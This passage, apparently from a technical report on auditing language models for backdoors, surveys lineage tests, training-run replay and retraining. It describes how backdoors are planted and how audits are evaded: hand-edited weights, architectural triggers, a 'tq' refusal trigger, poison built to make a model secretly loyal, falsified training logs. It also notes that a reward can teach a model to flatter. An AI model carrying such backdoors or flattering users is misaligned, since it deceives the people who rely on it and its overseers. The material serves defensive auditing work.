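With the usual training methods, shuffling the finished model gives the same result as shuffling the starting weights and then training. Training could therefore just as well have produced a shuffled copy as the original, and statisticians call the original and its copies exchangeable.

The auditor now measures how similar the original model is to the other model, for example by the distance between their weights, and does the same for each of *T* shuffled copies. If the models are unrelated, the original has no special status among the copies and is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is

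*p* = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1).

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. This one is exact, so an auditor who treats *p* ≤ 0.01 as a sign of common ancestry will wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

A toy layer with four units and one weight per unit shows the calculation. The reference has the weights (9, −4, 2, −11) and the suspect has (8, −5, 3, −10). Corresponding weights differ by 1, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The reference's four units can be arranged in 24 orders, and the other 23 all give a squared distance of at least 74. The original order is the closest of the 24, so *p* = 1/24, or about 0.04.

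If the suspect instead has the weights (−6, 7, 1, −2), the squared distance is 225 + 121 + 1 + 81 = 428, and 16 of the 23 other orders bring the reference at least as close. That gives *p* = 17/24, or about 0.71, which is no sign of a relationship.

The units in a real layer can be ordered in too many ways to try them all. Zhu and colleagues used 99 random shuffles, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/100. To get smaller p-values without more shuffles, they also used a measure whose chance distribution they could work out in advance. They paired each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match, and measured how closely the pairing followed the original order. They did this in each of the 32 layers and combined the p-values into one.

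They ran the tests on 21 published models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, the models had a common ancestor, and the tests identified all 69. With the pairing measure, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself, and the tests still clearly showed the link. In a separate test, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

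Comparing the models' answers would not have shown which models were related. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities and found that Llama 2 differed more from its descendant CodeLlama than from two independently trained models.

The exact p-value limits how often the test wrongly links two unrelated models, but that mistake only loses the auditor a usable reference. Missing a real link is more dangerous, because she then trusts a reference that may have inherited the suspect's backdoor, and no theorem limits how often that happens. The tests missed none of 69 related pairs, which would be consistent with a miss rate of about 4 per cent even if the pairs were independent. They come from only six families, so the evidence is weaker than that, and nobody had tried to hide how the models were related.

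### When someone has disguised the weights

It is easy to hide a relationship from this test. Someone who has fine-tuned a model can shuffle its units before publishing it, which doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 1 then no longer corresponds to unit 1 of the parent, so the test doesn't detect the relationship. The test also requires two models of the same design.

Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a version of the test that does not depend on the order of the units. In many language models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, called the gate and the up-projection, adjusts the gate slightly, and multiplies the two. Anyone who shuffles the gates has to shuffle the up-projections in the same way, or gates will be multiplied by the wrong up-projections and the model's answers will change. The test pairs the units of the two models once by their gates and once by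 their up-projections, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

Suppose someone disguises a copy of the parent model by moving unit 1 to position 3. Matching the gates then pairs unit 1 with unit 3, and matching the up-projections gives the same pair. In unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance. The test can also compare layers of different widths. For designs without gates, Zhu and colleagues train a small gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model, then compare the imitations. This correctly linked the older model GPT-2 to a fine-tuned version of it.

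To simulate a determined attacker, they took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, and replaced one layer at a time with a new layer twice as wide, which they trained from scratch to give the same outputs. The test still linked the replacement to the original in all 32 cases. It can also show which parts of two models are related. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This helps an auditor because a backdoor could enter through a few inherited layers.

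This version loses the guarantee, because Zhu and colleagues could not prove that it gives valid p-values. They tested it on the 141 unrelated pairs among their 21 models, and the results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. The argument about gates is a conjecture, and nobody can list every way of changing the weights while preserving the answers. The simulated attacker also replaced only one layer at a time, so someone able to rebuild all of them might do better.

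Neither version can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. This limitation matters less when choosing a reference, because siblings can also share a backdoor.

### When the suspect's weights are secret

Many suspects are commercial models that an auditor can only query. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, describe a test for this situation. It relies on the fact that language models remember the later part of their training data slightly better than the earlier part. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing shows faintly beneath later writing.)

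An auditor who has the reference's training data, in the order the developer used it, can test whether the suspect's probabilities reflect that order. She takes a large sample of passages *x*ᵢ and notes each one's position *t*ᵢ in the training run. She then obtains the probability *P*(*x*ᵢ) that the suspect gives each passage and calculates the rank correlation between log *P*(*x*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ. If the developer shuffled the data at random, as is common, a model with no connection to that run would show a positive correlation only by chance. The p-value is again exact, whatever the data contains.

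The effect is tiny, with correlations between about 0.001 and 0.1. As a rough guide, a correlation *r* over *n* passages lies about *r*√*n* standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is one standard deviation from zero, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about 16 per cent of the time. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten standard deviations from zero, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

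Some passages are easier to predict than others, and these differences can hide the effect. To correct for them, Kuditipudi and colleagues divide *P*(*x*ᵢ) by the probability that a third model gives the passage. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without the correction and about 10⁻¹⁹ with the best third model. But the auditor has to know that the third model is unconnected with the reference's training run, so she needs a little trusted information about the third model's history before she can establish more.

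Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data, and got p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or smaller in all but six cases. The three least detectable models had become much worse at predicting the original training text, so escaping the test seems to damage the model. The test also exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used research model. Its name and description indicate that it was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its memory matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

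Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that querying 64 million tokens is typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. This would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model. If the supplier returns text without probabilities, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from sampled answers. This gave a p-value of 0.00016 for one OLMo model, using three million passages and one sample for each.

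The data requirement is harder to meet, because most developers publish neither their training data nor its order. Even for one of the OLMo models, the order of the second pass through the data was unavailable. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test is much more practical with a fully open reference, whose developer publishes its training data and code, because then only the suspect is closed.

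Even so, this test covers less than a comparison of weights. It can show that the suspect descends from the training run whose data order the auditor has. If the reference and the suspect both descend from an older model, and she has only the data that the reference's developer used afterwards, she will miss the connection unless she also gets the order of the older model's data.

### What common data can do without common weights

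All of these p-values are valid whatever data the models trained on. This helps a company trying to prove that a rival copied its model, because the rival cannot attribute the result to similar training data. But it is a problem for an auditor worried about poisoned data, because a reference trained on that data can still pass.

Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran four tests at four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about the spread one would expect for unrelated models. The models were unrelated as the null hypothesis defines the term, so the tests were right to pass them. But the tests would also pass two models that had both been trained on every document in the same poisoned dataset.

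Shared training data can even make two separately trained models behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned descendant. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the outputs of two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data and found that they agreed on about 80 per cent of tokens. One of the two agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77 per cent. An older test based on such agreement would have wrongly classed the two separately trained models as related by ancestry, with a p-value of about 0.00001. An auditor might still want to know about the resemblance, because data that makes two models behave alike could also give them the same backdoor.

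These tests also cannot detect whether one model was trained on another's outputs. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count two models as independent if they have separate starting weights, even when one learned from text that the other wrote. A reference trained on the suspect's outputs would therefore pass, although it might have picked up the suspect's hidden behaviour along with its ordinary skills.

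How much a pass is worth therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from ancestry. Return to the auditor who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had tampered with the suspect, and whose comparison catches 90 per cent of tampering that the reference does not share. Suppose she thinks that, if the suspect is tampered, there is a 50 per cent chance that the reference shares the tampering: 45 points through common weights and 5 through everything else. If the comparison finds no difference, the chance that the suspect is tampered is about 6 per cent, as before. A perfect lineage test that found no common ancestor would reduce it to about 2 per cent. (This assumes that models with a common ancestor always share the tampering, and that common ancestry is equally likely whether or not the suspect is tampered.)

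Now suppose she had already chosen a reference from a different developer and put the chance of shared tampering at 10 per cent, with 3 points from common weights and 7 from everything else. The same test result would reduce the chance that the suspect is tampered only from 2.1 to 1.8 per cent. Most of the remaining chance would come from the other six rows of the inventory, where she depends on the developers' records of what they used.

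## Replaying the recorded training run on separate equipment

A developer's records can be incomplete, and someone who has tampered with a model may falsify them. An auditor can test the records by replaying the training with the recorded data, code and random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) and checking whether it produces the same weights. She uses different machines so that anything hidden in the developer's equipment cannot affect her result. Programmers developed the reasoning behind this check for an older problem, a backdoor in the tool that builds other software.

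### A backdoor that survives recompiling

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, the file of instructions that a computer runs. In 1974 Karger and Schell pointed out that a compromised compiler could insert malicious code into whatever it compiled, including the next version of itself. Ken Thompson made the problem famous in a 1984 lecture, as Wheeler recounts in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010).

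Thompson altered a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in for him. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete the attack from the source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, and recompiling it would not help, because the altered compiler would do the recompiling. Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and nobody there ever detected it.

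### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analysed a defence that Henry Spencer suggested in 1998. The auditor starts with the executable of a suspect compiler, A, and the source code its developer claims to have built it from. She also needs A's parent (the compiler the developer says he used to build A), the parent's source code, and another compiler, T, from elsewhere. She then takes four steps.

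1. She repeats the developer's build with the parent and confirms that it gives A. A compromised compiler can pass this test too, but a failure tells her that some input is missing. Wheeler found that such failures are common, because many organisations do not record everything that went into a build.
2. She compiles the parent's source code with T, which gives her a fresh copy of the parent.
3. She compiles A's source code with the fresh copy.
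4. She compares the result with A, bit for bit.

T will translate the parent's source code differently from the developer's tools, so the fresh copy and the original parent will be different files. But both are translations of the same program, so they should behave the same way and turn A's source code into identical files. If A has inherited a backdoor that is not in the source code, the auditor's version will lack it and the files will differ.

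Wheeler formally proves that a match means A does what its source code specifies. The proof assumes that T translates the parent's source code accurately, and that this source code describes a compiler that translates A's source code accurately. It also assumes that nothing in the auditor's equipment would alter the result. A separate proof shows that an honest compiler will match if the parent always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler applied the procedure to four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

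T can be slow, and it can even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not affect this result. If it did affect the result but differed from the backdoor in the developer's compiler, the files would differ and cause a false alarm. T would hide the attack only if it inserted the same alteration as the developer's compiler. A reference model has to meet much the same standard.

One objection is that separately written programs are less independent than they look. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written by different people to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that a self-reproducing backdoor takes deliberate and clever programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. This argument is convincing for accidents, but an attacker might have compromised both compilers. The auditor can guard against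 that by repeating the procedure with more compilers, since the attacker would then have to compromise all of them.

### What a match would show about a model

In training, the data, code and seeds correspond to the source code, the chips and system software to the compiler, and the weights to the executable. If the auditor's machines produce exactly the developer's weights, the recorded data and code are enough to explain the model. The table shows what a match would rule out if she replays the whole run.

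| Tampering | Would an exact replay reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swapped the finished weights | Yes |
| Someone trained the model on undeclared data | Yes |
| Altered chips or system software changed the calculation | Yes, unless the auditor's equipment makes the same change |
| Someone replaced the random numbers to hide a backdoor | Yes, if the numbers should come from a standard generator and a seed fixed in advance |
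| The run started from a model with a backdoor | Only if the auditor replays that model's training too |
| The recorded data contains poison | No |
| The recorded training code is malicious | No |

Wheeler's method also has the last limitation. It shows that a compiler matches its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code for malicious instructions, which Wheeler points out is far easier than reading an executable. But nobody can read a training set of trillions of tokens. If the same poisoned web pages went into both the suspect and the reference, an auditor who replays the reference's training will reproduce the backdoor exactly and get a match.

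The benefit of replay therefore depends on what kind of tampering the auditor fears. After choosing a reference from a different developer and finding no common ancestor, the auditor in the earlier example put the chance that the suspect was tampered with at 1.8 per cent. She still thought that a tampered suspect would share its tampering with the reference 7 times in 100. If 5 of those 7 points come from poisoned data and 2 from interference with the training runs, a successful replay of the reference lowers the 1.8 per cent to 1.6. If 1 point comes from data and 6 from interference, it lowers the chance to 1.1 per cent. (It can't go below about 1.0, because her comparison misses some tampering that the models do not share.)

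### Why two machines give different weights

The check requires an exact match, and repeating a training run does not normally produce one. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

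Training involves a vast number of such sums. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that the order of addition can change because different chips divide the work differently between their parallel units, and because of delays in reading from memory. They trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but runs on different types diverged.

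*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some machines round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed gives different random numbers on chips from different makers.

The simplest solution is to replay on the same type of chip. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, did this for fine-tuning jobs on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All 2,100 steps they replayed (each step is one update of the weights) matched exactly. The deterministic settings and record-keeping made training 13 to 50 per cent slower for a 7-billion-parameter model, with larger slowdowns for longer texts. But an auditor who uses the same chips and software as the developer loses some of the protection that the second compiler provides, because an alteration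 in the chip's design or in a shared software library would affect both runs.

### Exact matches on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues get the same results from different chips by controlling the rounding. The developer trains with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer's calculation. Rounding removes most small differences between chips, but sometimes two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way each close case was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way.

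They tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training produced identical weights on every pair of the three chip types. It took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass through a 1.1-million-token text. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so she used very little of the log, but the developer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need.

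The log lets a dishonest developer choose among slightly different results, about a million of them for a step with 20 close cases. All of them would still come from the declared data and code, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that he could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of his choice. They leave a full analysis to later work.

They also describe how to settle a dispute without a judge repeating the whole run. At every checkpoint, each side computes a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. Each side then repeatedly combines its hashes in pairs until one remains at the top. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work downwards to the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and the judge only has to repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. The scheme is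 called optimistic because nobody repeats the training unless a client becomes suspicious.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn instead make every machine add numbers in the same order. They used this method to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips over about four weeks. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check for an exact match.

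Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software on the same 48 chips, and nearly seven times slower when Donaghy and colleagues compared the two on eight chips. Partly for this reason, they trained on about a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and their model does worse on standard tests. A weaker reference model is likely to differ from the suspect model in more ways unrelated to tampering, which makes tampering harder to detect.

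No single auditor is likely to replay the whole run. At the reported speeds, one H100 chip would need about 15 minutes for each step and about two and a half years for the full run. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few steps. Someone checking a step just before a checkpoint may first have to replay the preceding 99 steps, which would take about a day on one H100.

They also write that a match lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present in the model. This claim is too strong, because an auditor can know every document a model learned from without knowing what it learned. The replays also lack diversity in one respect, because the library that fixes the order of the additions is Gensyn's own and proprietary. If every auditor relies on it, a malicious instruction in the library would affect the original run and all the replays alike. The equivalent of Wheeler's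 second compiler would be a separate implementation, written by another team, that follows the same order of operations.

### What a tolerance leaves open

Accepting a near match would avoid much of this work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a scheme in which the developer records intermediate weights, the data that led to each set of weights, signatures of that data, and settings such as the learning rule. A checker replays part of the run and measures how far her weights are from the recorded ones. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, a 2023 paper that builds on the scheme, gives the condition for a valid record as

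*d*(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*.

Here *θ*ᵢ is the recorded weights at point *i*, *x*ᵢ is the recorded data, and *g* is the training rule. The distance *d* between the recorded and replayed weights must not exceed the tolerance *ε*.

Small changes can add up under this rule because each check starts from the weights the developer recorded, including any change that passed an earlier check. A developer who shifts the weights in the same direction by just under 0.01 in each of 1,000 segments passes every check and can move the model by almost 10 in total, unless training counteracts the shifts.

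An attacker can also lie about the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how one set of examples can stand in for another when both change the weights in almost the same way. An attacker who trained on poisoned documents could look for harmless ones with nearly the same effect and record those instead. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a more general reason for caution. The distance between two models reduces all their weights to one number, so many different models can fall within the tolerance.

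Proof-of-learning had a different purpose. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, describe it as a way to support a claim to own a model, or to check work that someone was paid to do. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) says that checking a proof was meant to take less work than producing it honestly, and forging one was meant to take more. Both papers are among the published attacks on the scheme. Srivastava and colleagues attribute its weakness to its tolerance for differences between machines.

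In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to repair proof-of-learning with a method they call proof-of-training-data. The developer commits to a random seed in a way that others can verify, so he can't pick a convenient one later. A model also temporarily fits its most recent training examples unusually well, which helps the checker tell whether the developer used a recorded example. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures catch every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

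This is better evidence that the developer used the recorded data than that he used no other data. A checker who doesn't know what any undeclared examples look like can't test whether the model fits them. *PoTS*, by Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), says the method fails to detect backdoors, and Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection, since a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

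Seddik and colleagues' method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks training one step at a time. The auditor takes the weights from before a step, freezes the early layers, and recalculates the update only for the last layer or last few layers. Freezing the early layers should not change a single step's result for the other layers, because the whole update is calculated from the weights before the step. The auditor rejects the step if her result is further from the developer's than honest repetitions usually are.

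They tested the method on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When 10 per cent of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the trigger made the models refuse 16 to 56 per cent of legitimate requests. For most models, checking the last layer alone was enough to reveal poisoning at this level. For the Llama model, that check revealed the poisoning only when half the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. The check was sometimes three times faster than the training step, as with the Falcon model.

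All of these tests used at least 10 per cent poison. Bowers and colleagues planted their backdoor with about one poisoned example in a thousand, and there is no evidence that a check with a tolerance would detect so little. Seddik and colleagues also assume that the auditor has the same hardware as the developer, and they tested only fine-tuning. Detection got worse when they waited several steps before a check, because the frozen layers were by then out of date. An exact replay has no tolerance, so even one undeclared example will almost certainly change at least one bit of the recalculated weights, and therefore the hash.

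### Replaying a random sample

Replaying only part of a run saves computing time, but the auditor may miss the part that someone altered. Xia and colleagues give the formula for a random sample. If *k* of *N* recorded segments are altered and she replays *s* of them, the chance of picking at least one altered segment is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. Take a run with 1,000 segments, of which 5 are altered. If she replays 100, the chance that she misses all five is

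(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 0.59,

so she finds at least one with a probability of about 41 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance she has to replay 450 segments, nearly half the run.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 20 | 88% | 138 |

These figures apply to a developer who cheats to save money, because he has to skip work in many segments to save enough. Someone planting a backdoor may need to tamper with only one. Each step in the run by Donaghy and colleagues covered about 4.7 million tokens, which is many times the space needed for the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. Checking later segments would not expose the tampering. As Xia and colleagues point out, the developer can calculate every later step correctly from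 the altered weights, so a check of any of those steps alone will pass.

A backdoor inserted early in training might fade before the end, but the auditor shouldn't count on it. A sensible approach would be to replay all of the last segments and a sample of the earlier ones. She should also confirm that the first segment starts from the declared weights, each later segment starts exactly where the previous one ended, and the last one ends with the published model.

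The developer must not know beforehand which segments the checker will replay. In the system of Xia and colleagues, the developer first seals the record with hashes, so that he can't change it undetected, and a random draw then selects the steps. They tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run with two false entries and one skipped update. Of the ten steps drawn, the checker accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the record gave the update's size as zero and the replay gave about 0.085.

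Xia and colleagues also tried to improve on random selection by directing most of the checks to steps that looked unusual in the developer's own reports. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the most unusual 15 per cent of steps included 9 of 15 steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, this selection reduced audit time by 49 to 67 per cent when it suited the kind of cheating, and increased it by 38 per cent when it didn't. They needed to know which steps were altered to choose the sample sizes, and a real auditor would not know this. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also make the altered steps look ordinary or falsify the reports, so random selection is safer for checking a reference model.

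A full replay avoids the sampling problem but requires at least about as much computation as the original training. It can take less time, because many machines can replay different segments at once from the saved checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers replay as a way for a public data trust to verify that a developer used only the trust's data, and notes that checking every segment amounts to repeating the training.

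### What the developer has to record beforehand

Restarting a run requires more than a copy of the weights. Xia and colleagues list what else a checkpoint must contain, including the running averages that the training rule keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the training data. If any of these is missing, the replay can diverge from the original run, and an honest developer may fail the check.

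Storage is expensive for a large run. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a checkpoint contains every weight and, under the usual training rule, two running averages for each one. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 84 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take up 84 terabytes. The developer also has to keep an exact copy of the training data, because web pages change and disappear. The developer can save fewer checkpoints, but then the auditor has to replay longer segments.

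Disclosure may be a bigger obstacle than storage. The auditor needs the data, the code and the intermediate weights, which most companies treat as trade secrets, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitate. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that it trained the model as declared, without revealing the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step, but it requires giving the auditor access to everything.

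Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, distinguishes three levels of protection that an AI company might have. The last column adds what each level would mean for someone checking a reference model.

| Level | What the company does | What an auditor can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Audits the trained model | Test the model she receives, without knowing that it is the one in use |
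| Plan B | Also prevents anyone from swapping the model in use for another | Test the model in use, but not check how the company made it |
| Plan A | Also tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | Search the data for poison, and replay the run if the company kept the code, seeds and checkpoints too |

The note's author suspects that the leading companies are now at Plan C, and expects that Plan B will eventually be insufficient. Banerjee and Aarne also call for tamper-proof logs and auditable records of the data a developer used and its sources.

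Even Plan A would not catch poisoned data that looks ordinary. The Forethought note describes an attacker who gains access to a half-trained model, fine-tunes a copy to be secretly loyal, and works out how the copy's weights differ from the original's. The attacker then searches for innocent-looking examples that would move the original's weights in the same direction. The company would record these examples with the rest of the training data, so a replay would match the recorded run. The note suggests treating any data generated during the training run with extra caution and accepting it only if the company has tracked and vetted its source.

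The records also have to exist before the attack. Publishing hashes during training makes it hard for the developer or an intruder to rewrite the history later, whereas hashes computed after an incident show only what the files contained at that point. Forethought warns that companies may need to start building the infrastructure well before the risk emerges. If a developer did not save the seeds and the order of the data, nobody can replay the run exactly, and an auditor who wants a reference with a known history has to train a new one.

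## Retraining the reference from scratch, in full or in part

Fresh retraining trains a model from new random starting weights, using the same data, code and settings as before. Unlike a replay, it doesn't require the original seeds or checkpoints. But runs with different seeds end with different weights even when everyone is honest, so the auditor can't look for an exact match. She has to either compare how the old and new models behave or replace the old reference with the new one.

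### What new starting weights remove

Some tampering exists only in a model's weights. An attacker may have trained a backdoor into one of the model's ancestors, or written one in by hand. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed the weights of networks that were already trained. Their backdoors worked more than 96 per cent of the time on four datasets and four network designs, and could evade many existing defences. Searching the training data won't reveal such a backdoor, but a model trained from new random weights can't inherit it.

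Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tested retraining from scratch on an image classifier. They planted one backdoor by poisoning the training images and another by editing the weights, and confirmed that each worked more than 90 per cent of the time. They then kept the classifier's design, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. After this, the trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture, had no more effect than on a classifier that nobody had attacked. Fine-tuning the old weights on new pictures removed the hand-edited backdoor after one pass through the data, but the backdoor learned from poisoned images faded only slowly.

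The defender in this experiment changed both the data and the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that new weights alone protect against poisoned data. If the defender had reused the attacker's pictures, the new classifier would probably have learned the backdoor too.

### What the same recipe brings back

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this kind of relearning in language models. It studies distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", using teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing the string "tq". As a control, some students were trained without a teacher, on 3,000 requests with human-written answers. In 150 of these, the request ended in "tq" and the answer was the refusal. Llama and Gemma students with 1 billion parameters then refused 87 to 93 per cent of new requests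 ending in "tq". A Qwen student half that size did not learn the backdoor from the same examples. The poisoned examples were evidently enough to teach the backdoor to two of the three model families without a backdoored teacher, though these students started from ready-made weights, not random ones.

Reusing malicious training code to retrain the reference can also reinsert a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes code that creates poisoned examples while the model trains, so an auditor who searched the stored dataset would not find them. The attacker never needs to see the finished weights.

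The code that defines the network's design can also contain a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues gave their classifier an extra connection that carries the original picture past the early trained layers to a step near the end. There, a fixed formula looks for the trigger. With a pixel's brightness *v* running from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a simple version calculates

(*eᵛ* − 1)¹⁰.

The formula for white pixels gives about 224 for a white pixel, about 0.01 for a black one and 0 for a mid-grey one. A white patch therefore sends large numbers to the later layers, while an ordinary picture adds almost nothing. A matching formula for black pixels makes the detector respond to a checkerboard. Training doesn't adjust these formulas, so the backdoor survived when the defender retrained every weight. The trigger made the face classifier label every picture as Will Smith.

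This attack is crude. In the version Bober-Irizar and colleagues built, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, and someone who reads the design can look for the direct connection. Their experiments also don't show how well the attack would work in a language model. Even so, the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes survival after full retraining as a hallmark of such backdoors.

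If the auditor also reuses a compromised source of random numbers, she could reproduce the hidden pattern that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

Retraining has a less predictable effect on poison that an attacker has fitted to one half-trained model, like the innocent-looking examples in Forethought's scenario. The same examples might not harm a new model, because its weights are different, but the auditor shouldn't rely on this. Poison can work on models other than the one used to design it. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an attacker tunes poison on her own model so that somebody else's model will learn secret responses from it. Poison tuned on a model with 1.4 billion parameters worked on one with 135 million. The p-value for the secret responses was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which was stronger evidence of poisoning than when the attacker used a model the same size as the victim's.

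The training process can also produce an unwanted goal that nobody planted. If it rewards answers that please the user, a model may learn to flatter, and another run with the same rewards will probably teach the same thing. This isn't tampering, but the auditor may still want to know about it. Let *q* be the chance that a single run of the recipe produces the goal. If the suspect has the goal, a fresh run will expose it by lacking it, with probability 1 − *q*. That probability is 90 per cent for a goal that one run in ten acquires, but only 5 per cent for a goal that 95 per cent of runs acquire. Retraining is therefore least likely to expose the goals that the recipe produces most reliably, and because the auditor doesn't know *q* for a hidden goal, she can't calculate her chance of finding it.

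A behaviour can also recur in a slightly different form. Sumit and colleagues trained each kind of backdoored teacher three times, with different seeds and therefore different poisoned examples. The Llama teachers trained with "tq" at the end of the request as the trigger practically always refused when it was present, but one also refused about 91 per cent of requests ending in other two-letter strings, while another refused only about 39 per cent. Two models poisoned in the same way could therefore respond alike to the trigger but differently to similar inputs, and that difference might give an auditor a clue.

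Agreement between two runs of the same recipe is weak evidence that the recipe is clean. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that someone tampered with her reference through its weights or ancestors, and a further 2 per cent chance that they did so through the recipe. A fresh run removes the first risk, so the new model has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. If she wants to keep the old model, she can compare it with the new one. If the comparison catches 90 per cent of the tampering that only the old model carries and never raises a false alarm, finding no difference lowers the old model's risk from 5 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the recipe, and ten more runs would not reduce that part. A difference would be more informative, because it would point to the old weights, unless ordinary variation between seeds could explain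 it.

### The price of a full run

A common formula for the computation needed to train a language model is

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to change the weights.

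Take a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

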